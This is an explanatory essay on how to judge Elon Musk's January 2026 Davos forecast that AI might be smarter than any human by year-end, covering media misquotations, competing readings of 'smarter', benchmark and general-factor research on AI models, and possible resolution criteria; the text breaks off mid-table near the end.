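# How Elon Musk's January 2026 forecast of AI smarter than any human by year-end fared

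## What Musk predicted at Davos

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, on 22 January 2026 that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of that year, and no later than the year after. The forecast is hard to judge because Musk did not say what he meant by "smarter", and AI can be far better than people at one kind of intellectual work and worse at another. He also said only that such AI might exist by the end of 2026, and his firm deadline, the end of 2027, has not yet passed.

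Musk had a commercial interest in AI because he led xAI, which makes the Grok AI models. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

### The conversation with Larry Fink

This was Musk's first appearance at Davos. Brezar's *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance* describes him as a last-minute addition to the schedule. He had mocked the event for years. CBS News' *Elon Musk, a fierce Davos critic, tells World Economic Forum* quotes his 2023 complaint that the Forum was turning into "an unelected world government". His interviewer was Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock and interim co-chair of the Forum. Fink began by telling the audience to clap louder and ended by calling Musk a great friend.

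Musk and Fink spent most of the half hour talking about rockets, solar power, humanoid robots, ageing and self-driving cars. The forecast took up about thirty seconds near the end. Rev's time-stamped transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF*, shows Fink's question at 26 minutes 47 seconds and the end of Musk's answer before 27:36. Musk had just argued that within two or three years the cheapest place to run AI would be in solar-powered data centres in orbit. Fink then asked him to look 10 or 20 years ahead and describe "success with AI or space technology". He also asked whether Musk was more certain about the next three years, five or ten.

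Musk replied that he did not know what would happen in ten years, and turned to nearer dates. Fink had not asked when AI would overtake people. Musk brought up that comparison himself. The World Economic Forum's own transcript has him making three claims:

1. By the end of 2026, "we might have AI that is smarter than any human".
2. This will happen "no later than next year", which means by the end of 2027. He put "I would say" in front of it.
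3. "Probably by 2030 or 2031", AI will be "smarter than all of humanity collectively".

Claims 1 and 2 give an early date and an outer date for the same event, and together they are the Davos forecast. Claim 3 is about a different and much more demanding event, because an AI could outdo any single mathematician and still fall short of what all mathematicians achieve together. Rev's transcript differs from the Forum's in small ways, such as where Musk stumbled over a word, but both have "might" in the first claim and "no later than next year" in the second.

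Musk did not define "smarter" or propose a test for it. He did not name any AI system, including his own company's Grok. Nobody in the conversation used the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", which other speakers at Davos used that week. The only reason he gave for the forecast was "the rate at which AI is progressing", which he did not quantify.

Earlier in the talk, Musk said that the production of AI chips was growing exponentially and that the cost of AI was plummeting every year. Either point could have supported his forecast, but he was answering questions about bottlenecks and about who would benefit, and he did not connect them to it. He also said that electricity was the limiting factor, and that perhaps later in 2026 the industry would make more chips than it could switch on. He did not say whether a power shortage might delay AI smarter than any human.

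Fink did not press him. He said "Wow" after the second claim, and after the third he moved on to what had inspired Musk in life. A few minutes later, when asked for last words, Musk told the audience that for quality of life it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right.

*Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported a nearly identical earlier forecast by Musk, with the end of 2025 as the likely date.

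### How reports changed the wording

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, later complained that most of the media do not know what to do with Musk's predictions. He was writing about a newer prediction, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), but the Davos coverage gives him some support, because a reader in January 2026 could have understood Musk to be making any of half a dozen different forecasts, depending on the newspaper.

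The most common change was the loss of "might". The headline of NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* changed it to "will", as did a machine-written summary near the top of the page, though the article itself quoted Musk correctly. In Free Malaysia Today's *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all* (2026), Musk predicts that the AI boom "will have models" smarter than any human by the end of the year, and the article's quotation of him begins at "smarter", just after the place where he said "might". eNCA's *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all*, a shorter copy of the same story, repeats the sentence. Brezar, writing for Euronews, likewise had Musk predicting that AI would pass any individual by the end of 2026, and left out "no later than next year". Davies (2026), in the Euronews round-up *AI at Davos 2026*, kept both that phrase and the "might".

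The change affects how the forecast is scored. A forecast that such AI *will* exist by the end of 2026 is wrong if it does not exist on 31 December, but Musk allowed for another year.

Other outlets made the outer date firmer than Musk had. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) quoted him as saying "Definitely by next year". In the transcript he says "I would say no later than next year", and he uses the word "definitely" elsewhere, when he says that people are living in the most interesting time in history. The article also says he attributed the speed of progress to advances in computing power and AI software, an explanation he did not give.

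NDTV's second piece, *Davos 2026*, changed Musk's meaning the most. It reported him as saying that AI was "already" smarter than any individual human, which is a claim about the present rather than a forecast. The transcript contains no such statement. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) stayed closer to his meaning, reporting that AI "could be" smarter than any individual that year, but it presented its own paraphrase as a quotation and omitted 2027.

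Two reports got the dates wrong. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk warns AI could surpass human intelligence by 2031* (2026) says AI will surpass any individual perhaps by the end of 2026 and almost certainly by 2031. This applies the date from Musk's third claim to his second, which extends his deadline by four years. Inside Telecom's *Musk Tells Davos AI Will Be Smarter than Humanity by Early 2027* gives dates that are too early. Its headline dates the claim about humanity at least three years too early, and its first paragraph says AI will surpass any individual by the end of 2025, which was three weeks before Musk spoke.

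Even the Forum's own staff shortened the forecast. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026) kept "might" but left out the later date. The Forum's live blog, *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), reported only the claim about all of humanity and gave it as "By 2030", leaving out "probably" and 2031. CBS News led with the robots and did not mention the AI forecast.

### The terms needed to judge it

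Musk spoke of "AI" in general, so one sufficiently able AI would be enough to make him right. His forecast can therefore be judged by the best AI in existence at a given time, usually called a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its moment. Exact definitions vary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes both models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests.

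The difference between an AI model and an AI system affects any comparison with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Developers can also add software for particular tasks, such as a calculator for mathematics. The same model can therefore score differently depending on its *test setup*, meaning the software, instructions, tools and budget it has during the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing the whole system, since that is what people will use. It concedes that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

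A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how a metric such as accuracy reduces performance on many tasks to a single number. Two systems with the same score may have failed on different tasks, and a score alone doesn't show how a system compares with people.

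For that, researchers need a *human baseline*, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want the people to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the AI. As a general reference group, they propose a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that, in practice, researchers tend to compare AI with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or their own collaborators, so whether an AI counts as "human-level" depends on the benchmark and on which people took the test.

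This is a particular problem for Musk's phrase because "any human" includes the best people alive, and few studies recruit them. An AI that beats the average of forty chemistry graduate students may still lose to a leading chemist. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI about as able as a person across most intellectual tasks. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can be used almost anywhere human intelligence is needed. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, came up with the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book defined AGI differently, as having some self-understanding and the ability to solve varied problems and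 learn to solve new ones. Neither definition requires an AI to beat every living person, so a system could qualify as AGI and still fall short of what Musk described. Burnell and colleagues add that people now use the term loosely for many kinds of capable AI, and that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward it.

*Superintelligence* usually means AI far above the best people in nearly all intellectual fields. News reports blur the term with AGI. Davies defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive capabilities and superintelligence as AI that surpasses them, so the two barely differ. Inside Telecom presented the Davos forecast as one about AGI, while Business Today wrote of "super-intelligent" AI. By the usual definitions, the AI Musk described would exceed AGI, but whether it would amount to superintelligence depends on how one reads "smarter". Since September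 2026, the US administration has also used "superintelligence" as its name for AI of every kind.

The last term, *resolution criterion*, comes from forecasting and means a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. Someone who predicts rain in London tomorrow has to say which weather station counts and how many millimetres are enough, or two honest people may disagree about whether a drizzle counts. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, specifies its questions so that everyone understands, before and after, which outcomes count. Musk gave deadlines but did not say which tasks the AI must do, which people it must beat, or who decides. Anyone who scores the forecast now has to choose the rule after seeing much of the evidence, and a supporter and a sceptic will be tempted to choose different ones.

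## What "smarter than any human" could mean

The phrase "smarter than any human" does not specify how to combine many separate abilities into one comparison, so people can agree about every score an AI has achieved and still disagree about whether it meets that description. Most of the disagreement is among three readings of the phrase.

### The three readings and their logic

In the table below, s(x, t) is the score that x, a person or an AI, gets on task t. The weight w(t) is how much task t counts. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so equal weights give the ordinary average.

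| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | One AI system's average over many kinds of thinking is above that of every individual person | For every person h: Σ w(t)·s(AI, t) > Σ w(t)·s(h, t) |
| Every-task | On each intellectual task, the AI is better than the best person at that task | For every task t and every person h: s(AI, t) > s(h, t) |
| Some-tasks | The AI beats the best people on some demanding intellectual tasks | For some demanding tasks t, and for every person h: s(AI, t) > s(h, t) |

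The every-task reading implies the other two. If the AI scores higher on each task, it has the higher average under any weights, and it also beats everyone on whichever tasks are demanding. The other two readings imply neither the every-task reading nor each other. For example, an AI can have the best average in the world without being the best at any task, so the overall reading does not imply the some-tasks reading.

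The some-tasks reading requires the AI to beat everybody at the same task. It is far easier for the AI to beat each person at some task if the task can be different for each person. A translation app that covers a hundred languages can do this because nobody speaks all of them, even if a good human translator beats the app in each language.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three people, two AIs and three intellectual tasks, each scored out of 100. The first AI is good at all three tasks, while the second is much better at some than at others.

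| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 95 | 40 | 50 | 61.7 | 57.0 |
| Person B | 45 | 92 | 55 | 64.0 | 60.4 |
| Person C | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| All-rounder AI | 90 | 90 | 85 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Lopsided AI | 99 | 99 | 20 | 72.7 | 51.6 |

The all-rounder has a far higher average than any person and beats each of them on two of the three tasks. But A beats it on the first task, B on the second and C on the third, so it is below the best person on every task. It is smarter than any human on the overall reading, but not on the other two readings.

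The lopsided AI beats the best person on two tasks, so it passes the some-tasks reading if those tasks are demanding. It also passes the overall reading when the tasks are weighted equally, averaging 72.7 to C's 70. But it is worse than everyone at the third task, and if that task is given a weight of 0.6, the AI's average drops to 51.6, below all three people, even though its abilities are the same.

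A small change in the weights would end its lead. If the first two tasks share the remaining weight equally, C overtakes it once the third task counts for more than about 36%, up from 33% under equal weights. The all-rounder's lead is much safer, because one task would have to carry more than 85% of the weight before any of the three people caught up.

A tester can also change the weights without mentioning them. If the tester replaces the third task with three similar ones and takes a plain average of all five, that kind of thinking counts for 0.6 of the score. Anyone who publishes an average over a list of benchmarks has made such a choice. For example, a list with ten coding tests and one test of social judgement favours a good programmer.

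The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, analyse words such as "healthy" or "athletic", which sum up several qualities at once. They argue that ordinary language usually doesn't fix how much each quality counts, so comparisons like "healthier than" are often vague. For them, a comparison is definitely true if it holds under every way of combining the qualities that the context allows, and definitely false if it holds under none. The all-rounder is then definitely smarter than A, B and C, unless the context allows somebody to give nearly all the weight to one task. There is no definite answer for the lopsided AI.

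Averaging also needs a common scale. Ten points on one task must equal some known number of points on another, whereas the every-task and some-tasks readings require only knowing who came first on each task. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* considers the case in which some qualities can only be ranked and others can be measured. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that several plausible rules for combining such qualities contradict one another. AI leaderboards mix scales in a similar way. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard that has mostly percentages of correct answers but also a chess-style rating. Zhu had to convert every score to a distance from the average model before comparing them, and a different conversion could change the averages.

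### What ordinary usage favours

The overall reading is closest to how people compare one another. Someone who calls Ann smarter than Bob doesn't take it back after learning that Bob is better at crosswords. Musk's wording also fits this reading, since he contrasted "any human" with "all of humanity collectively", and so was comparing AI with a whole person.

Musk's "any" applies to humans, and a listener has to add "at everything" to get the every-task reading. The word "any" makes that reading appealing, because a living mathematician who still out-thinks the AI in her own field seems to be a human it is not smarter than. But by the same standard, almost nobody would be smarter than anybody else. D'Ambrosio and Hedden raise this objection to the general rule that one thing must match another in every respect to count as at least equal to it overall. Under that rule, A, B and C could not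 be ranked at all, since each is best at something.

Usage offers less support for the some-tasks reading. People do say that a friend is smarter than they are about money, but they add the "about money". The timing of Musk's forecast also counts against this reading. Chess programs had been beating the best human players for decades by January 2026, so Musk would have been forecasting something that had already happened.

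D'Ambrosio and Hedden also discuss the linguist Galit Sassoon's proposal that a person counts as intelligent if they reach a standard on enough dimensions. With the standard at 80, each person in the table reaches it once, the lopsided AI twice and the all-rounder three times, so both AIs are smarter than every person. With the standard at 50, C reaches it three times and the lopsided AI only twice. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this kind of counting can produce a tie between two people even when one is better at everything, if both reach the standard on the same dimensions. Counting task-by-task wins instead ignores the size of the gap. The lopsided AI beats the all-rounder by two tasks to one, although its average is almost 16 points lower.

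The most defensible reading of Musk's phrase is therefore the overall one, provided the AI's average stays above everyone's under any reasonable choice of tasks and weights. The every-task reading is a much harder standard, which some people do have in mind, and the some-tasks reading is too weak on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that more evidence about what an AI can do will not settle a claim that AGI has arrived until the parties agree on what counts as AGI.

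### Uneven ability

For people, the choice of reading matters less than the table suggests, because few people are specialists as extreme as A, B and C. D'Ambrosio and Hedden remark that a person is quite unlikely to combine extremely high verbal intelligence with extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a rule for using the word "intelligent" can perhaps ignore such cases. Those uneven combinations are the cases that matter when the word is applied to AI.

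Researchers describe this uneven performance as *jagged*. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea of a "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Users have difficulty predicting where a model will fail. A change of phrasing or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to rely on for a particular job.

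AI abilities are also uneven across broad kinds of thinking. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Language, social cognition, and memory for facts and meanings were among the strongest, while object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) and planning and simulating actions were among the weakest. Infants acquire object permanence long before they build up factual knowledge, so the order of difficulty is very different for AI and humans. Some systems scored higher overall than others, but their relative strengths and weaknesses were broadly the same. The two highest-scoring systems were Google's Gemini 3 models, which later models have overtaken.

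One explanation is that training improves some skills more than others. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited amount of adjustment to a model. If most of the adjustment keeps going to a few skills, the gains must end up uneven. The paper also proves that prioritizing one skill holds others back, unless the skills share enough structure for progress in one to help the rest. How much structure skills share is largely an empirical question, and it bears on whether AI has anything like general intelligence.

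### Is there one general intelligence score?

Psychologists have a candidate measure of how smart a person is, called the *general factor* or *g*. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests go together. People who do better than average on a test of verbal reasoning also tend to do better than average on a test of numerical reasoning, and the same holds across all kinds of cognitive tests, as *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* explains. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with *g*, a single number per person. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's test scores, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, and it helps to predict school results, job performance and health.

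The general factor comes from correlations between scores on different tasks, which exist only if people's scores differ. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no general factor, however high those scores were. The scores in the table would not produce one either, because people who do well at one task tend to do worse at the others.

Many psychologists go further and say that *g* is a thing inside each head that makes a person good at everything, but Conway and colleagues argue against this. In their theory, every test draws on several mental processes, and no single process is needed for all tests. Scores go together because different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, particularly those that control attention. The general factor is then a result of the correlations, not their cause.

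Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, studied variation within individuals more directly. They had 101 young adults do nine tasks, such as memorising word lists and comparing strings of digits, on about 100 days each, and tested whether a person's scores on different tasks rose and fell together. The general factor was much less prominent within a person over time than between people, and the pattern varied from one person to the next. The study doesn't rule out a general ability, because day-to-day fluctuation reflects only one aspect of how a mind is organised. But it shows that a pattern found by comparing people may not describe any one person.

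Researchers have since run the same statistics on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They find an even stronger common factor:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, over 17 benchmarks. For benchmarks in different categories the median was still 0.68. (A value of 1 would mean that two benchmarks always put the models in the same order.)
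- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.
- Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026 with twelve benchmarks and put it at 79%, for the 96 model versions that had all twelve scores.

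Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half the variation, for a broader set of benchmarks with a lot of missing data.

Part of this common factor reflects when the models were released. Newer models are better at nearly everything because their developers built them to be, so mixing old and new models makes all the scores rise together. A group of schoolchildren aged six to sixteen would show the same effect. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date closely tracked the main factor, but could not precisely estimate the reduction after adjusting for date.

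A single number also misses some differences between models. After Krakauer removed the common factor, models that were relatively good at hard science questions tended to be relatively bad at school arithmetic and coding exercises. He suspects that models have become more specialised since 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering, but he had complete data for only four models trained this way. Epoch AI found a weak second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models were better at acting as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. With the statistical methods that fitted best, Zhu could predict a model's score on an unseen benchmark somewhat better from three factors than from a single average, but the result reversed with another family of methods.

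Studies also disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study in 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to the tests, because factors mean little unless the tests cover most aspects of intelligence. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ryan Kearns notes that scores on different tests mostly rose together in both studies.

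AI ability can be jagged even when there is a strong common factor. Three versions of the lopsided AI might score 79, 79 and 0, then 89, 89 and 10, then 99, 99 and 20 on the three tasks. All three scores rise by 10 points from each version to the next, so one factor explains all the differences between versions, yet every version is still very bad at the third task. Correlations show whether models that are better at one task are also better at another, but they don't measure how any model compares with a person.

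The common factor matters more for forecasting. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs very different tasks, so raising it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them all only because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. In the deep world, an AI that has passed everyone on average should soon close its remaining gaps, so the overall and every-task readings would come true close together. They could come true years apart in the contingent world, where each gap takes its own data and effort to close. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as perhaps stronger evidence.

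### IQ scores for AI

An IQ score places a person on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. On the face of it, an AI with a higher IQ than any person would be smarter than any human in the overall sense.

Such a number is appealing because it compares the AI with people, which most benchmark scores don't do, and because it comes from varied tests whose weights psychologists fixed long before anyone was promoting an AI. The research on common factors also supports using one. If a single average captures most of the differences between AI models (Zhu's average explained 77% of the variation on benchmarks left out of it), a single score is a reasonable way to rank them against one another.

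*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that before using a test to rank AI against people, a researcher must establish *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test measures the same thing in both groups. In the statistical model behind a test, each question has a difficulty and a link to the underlying ability. If these values differ between people and AI, the same total score can reflect different abilities. For example, repeating a long list of digits backwards is a measure of a person's working memory, which is correlated with reasoning, but a computer program may be able to do it only because the digits are still in its input.

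This undermines the inference that makes IQ useful. An employer who learns that an applicant has a very high IQ can guess that she will cope with tasks the test didn't include, because those abilities go together in people. Nobody can assume the same of an AI with a different pattern of strengths. The AI may also have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training.

Publishers of IQ tests set the scale by testing a few thousand people, which is enough to find out what a one-in-a-thousand score looks like. To rank above all eight billion people on the same bell curve, an AI would need an IQ of about 195, and no sample could show what performance corresponds to that score. An AI's IQ score can support the claim that it did better on certain puzzles than most people do, but it can't establish that the AI is smarter than every human.

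### Hard cases

A pocket calculator beats every human at long multiplication. Whether it counts as smarter than any human under the some-tasks reading depends on whether long multiplication is demanding, and people's opinion of that changed once machines could do it. "Demanding" therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on what machines can do, such as how much training and effort a person needs to do the task well. Otherwise sceptics can exclude each task as soon as an AI masters it, and enthusiasts can include any task that computers are good at.

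The calculator also raises the question of what the person may use. Krakauer thinks testing a modern AI without its tools is like testing an educated person who may not write anything down, and that people should have their usual tools too. But those tools now include AI. A person who can consult the AI being tested can copy its answers and do at least as well on most tasks, so no AI could be clearly smarter than a human equipped with it. For Musk's phrase to be worth testing, the people need ordinary tools, such as paper, books and perhaps a calculator, and no access to a rival AI.

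A chess program is a clearer case, because chess is demanding by anyone's standard. Epoch AI gives the similar example of AlphaGo, which played the board game go better than any human and could do nothing else. Such programs meet the some-tasks reading but not the other two, and hardly anyone would call them smarter than every human. If there were thousands of them, one for each task, each task would have an AI that beats the best person, but no single system would do so at every task unless another program could choose which specialist to call and combine the results. That combination would count, because it would be a general system.

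The third case, a model that has read almost everything but cannot learn a new job, is closer to current AI. If it started in an insurance office on the same day as a bright school-leaver, it would know far more about insurance law. Six weeks later, the school-leaver would know which surveyor tends to overestimate, which clients need a phone call and why the manager rejected last month's report, while the model would still approach each claim as it did on the first day. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls this weakness "amnesia" in the AI systems of the time, which had to learn the context afresh in each interaction. It warns that developers can use another strength to compensate for such a gap, for example by having the model search a store of documents, and that this creates an illusion of generality.

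If "smarter than any human" means better at every intellectual task, this model fails, provided that learning a job counts as one. If it means smarter overall, the outcome depends on how much weight learning gets, and it gets none in a set of tests that each take an afternoon. The model can fairly use notes to cover the gap, as people with poor memories do, if the notes let it do the job in week six as well as the school-leaver does.

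If A, B and C work as a team and give each task to whoever is best at it, they score 95, 92 and 90, an average of 92.3. The all-rounder AI averages 88.3, which is higher than any of the three alone but lower than the team. Musk makes the same distinction when he gives a later date for AI smarter than humanity collectively than for AI smarter than any human. The every-task reading is demanding because an AI must beat this team on every task to meet it, and no individual in the table comes close to doing that.

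Real teams can do better than their best member when people catch one another's mistakes, or do worse when they argue. Many copies of an AI model can also work as a team on one problem. Comparing a thousand copies with one person is fair if the claim is about what AI can do, as long as the tester reports the number of copies and the cost.

### Which abilities count

Physical skill is the easiest to leave out, because the three readings are about thinking and we don't usually judge people's intelligence by their physical skill. Musk also gave robots a separate timetable. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he expects Tesla's humanoid robots to move from simple to more complex factory tasks by the end of 2026, and the company to sell them to the public by the end of 2027. So by his account, AI smarter than any human might arrive before robots were ready for people's homes. Reasoning about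 the physical world should still count. For example, it takes thought to work out the order in which to move furniture through a narrow door, even if someone else does the lifting.

It is less clear whether social judgement counts as intelligence. People describe a colleague as very smart but hopeless with people, which suggests that they see the two as separate. But much of a good lawyer's, teacher's or diplomat's work is figuring out what others believe, want and will do next, and it would be odd not to call that intelligence. The comparison should include social judgements that can be marked right or wrong, but not charm or the trust people place in someone because she is human. Written tests cover only some of these judgements, and an AI that correctly answers questions about a character's beliefs might still misjudge a tense negotiation.

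Learning over time has the strongest claim to be included. Conway and colleagues note that psychologists who study the workplace often equate general intelligence with the ability to learn, and in everyday speech "smart" nearly means "quick to learn". Leaving it out would favour an AI that knows a great deal over a person who can master something new. But learning is slow and expensive to test, because an experiment on learning a job over six weeks takes six weeks and its human participants must be paid.

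## How the phrase could be turned into a test

A usable test of "smarter than any human" must specify which AI system counts, which people it has to beat, on which tasks, by how much, by what date, and who judges. Musk specified only the dates and, by saying "any human", the people.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines a similar claim, that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they did better than a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Definitions based on economic value gave no answer because they need evidence about AI replacing workers.

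### What the criterion must fix

Even "any human" needs a statement of the conditions people work under, since they do better with more time and better tools. *AI and Its Consequences*, a list of AI predictions, includes a well-worded question about whether AI will outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. It specifies that the people work without AI help and that the measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

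The tasks should be new to the AI. According to Krakauer, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, argues that benchmarks measure skill and not intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to keep the tasks private and an independent party to check the tasks and the results.

A precise task can still be a poor measure of intelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) discusses Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to give an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. A judge would only have to check the bank balance, but an AI could pass by being good at one kind of trading.

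The criterion must say whether the AI has to exist by the deadline or be publicly known by then. Musk said "we might have" such AI, which suggests it has to exist. But a judge can only assess what is known, and a company could finish a model in December and reveal it in March.

The judge should have nothing to gain from either verdict, which rules out Musk, the heads of rival AI companies, and anyone who has bet against the forecast. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a definition of AGI written by a company that profits from it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but there is reason to suspect it.

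### Which system counts

Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrating a system's ability is enough and that the developer need not release it, since laws or safety concerns can delay a release. By that principle, a company's internal models count. But outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they can't use. A reasonable compromise is to accept an unreleased model if outsiders have tested it or can check its work themselves, as they can with a mathematical proof.

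A team of agents (copies of a model working together) counts as one system if it starts from a single instruction and divides up the work itself. If an engineer steps in every few hours to drop bad ideas and reassign agents, the result is partly the engineer's.

A similar problem arises with the test setup. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a "scaffold", a program that leads a model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to create helper agents. This makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Scaffolds show what AI can do, but an engineer who builds one for a particular task may put part of the solution into it. The fairest rule is to allow any setup that the developer fixed before seeing the tasks and uses for all of them.

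Some forecasting questions are much looser. The Manifold question *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* allowed any amount of scaffolding. If nobody published a result in time, its creator would estimate whether one engineer could get an existing AI to out-forecast the community with four months of work. The answer could therefore depend on the creator's opinion of what AI could do rather than on a demonstrated result.

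Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that a history quiz no longer measures an AI's memory if the AI can search the internet while taking it.

The budget covers time, money and the number of attempts. Burnell and colleagues remark that a system which fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one which takes six hours. Attempts matter because a model can give a different answer each time. If it solves a problem on 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the system picks out the right answer itself, it has solved the problem at 20 times the cost. If a person has to pick it out, the system has only produced a list of candidates.

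### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every task that a computer can simulate. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it like this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be a person or a program.
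- μ is an environment, such as a chess game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and in which the total reward is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
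- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on the same principle. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58.

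This is the overall reading expressed mathematically as a weighted average over many tasks. It gives a low score to specialists such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess but little elsewhere, and chess has a tiny weight because it is a complex environment. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic program that keeps a table of what worked before would score higher than Deep Blue.

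Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general way to find K. Proving that a program is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run for ever without anyone being able to prove that they do. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes a practical test hard to build.

The weights are also open to dispute. The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They argue that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) cites a result that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Both can be true, because 20 bits is a small difference in program length but changes a weight by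 a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The formula therefore leaves open how much each task should count, so it is useful as a definition of general ability but can't settle Musk's forecast.

### Percentiles of people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI by the share of people it outperforms. They also separate *narrow* systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from *general* ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Their examples date from 2023.

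| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
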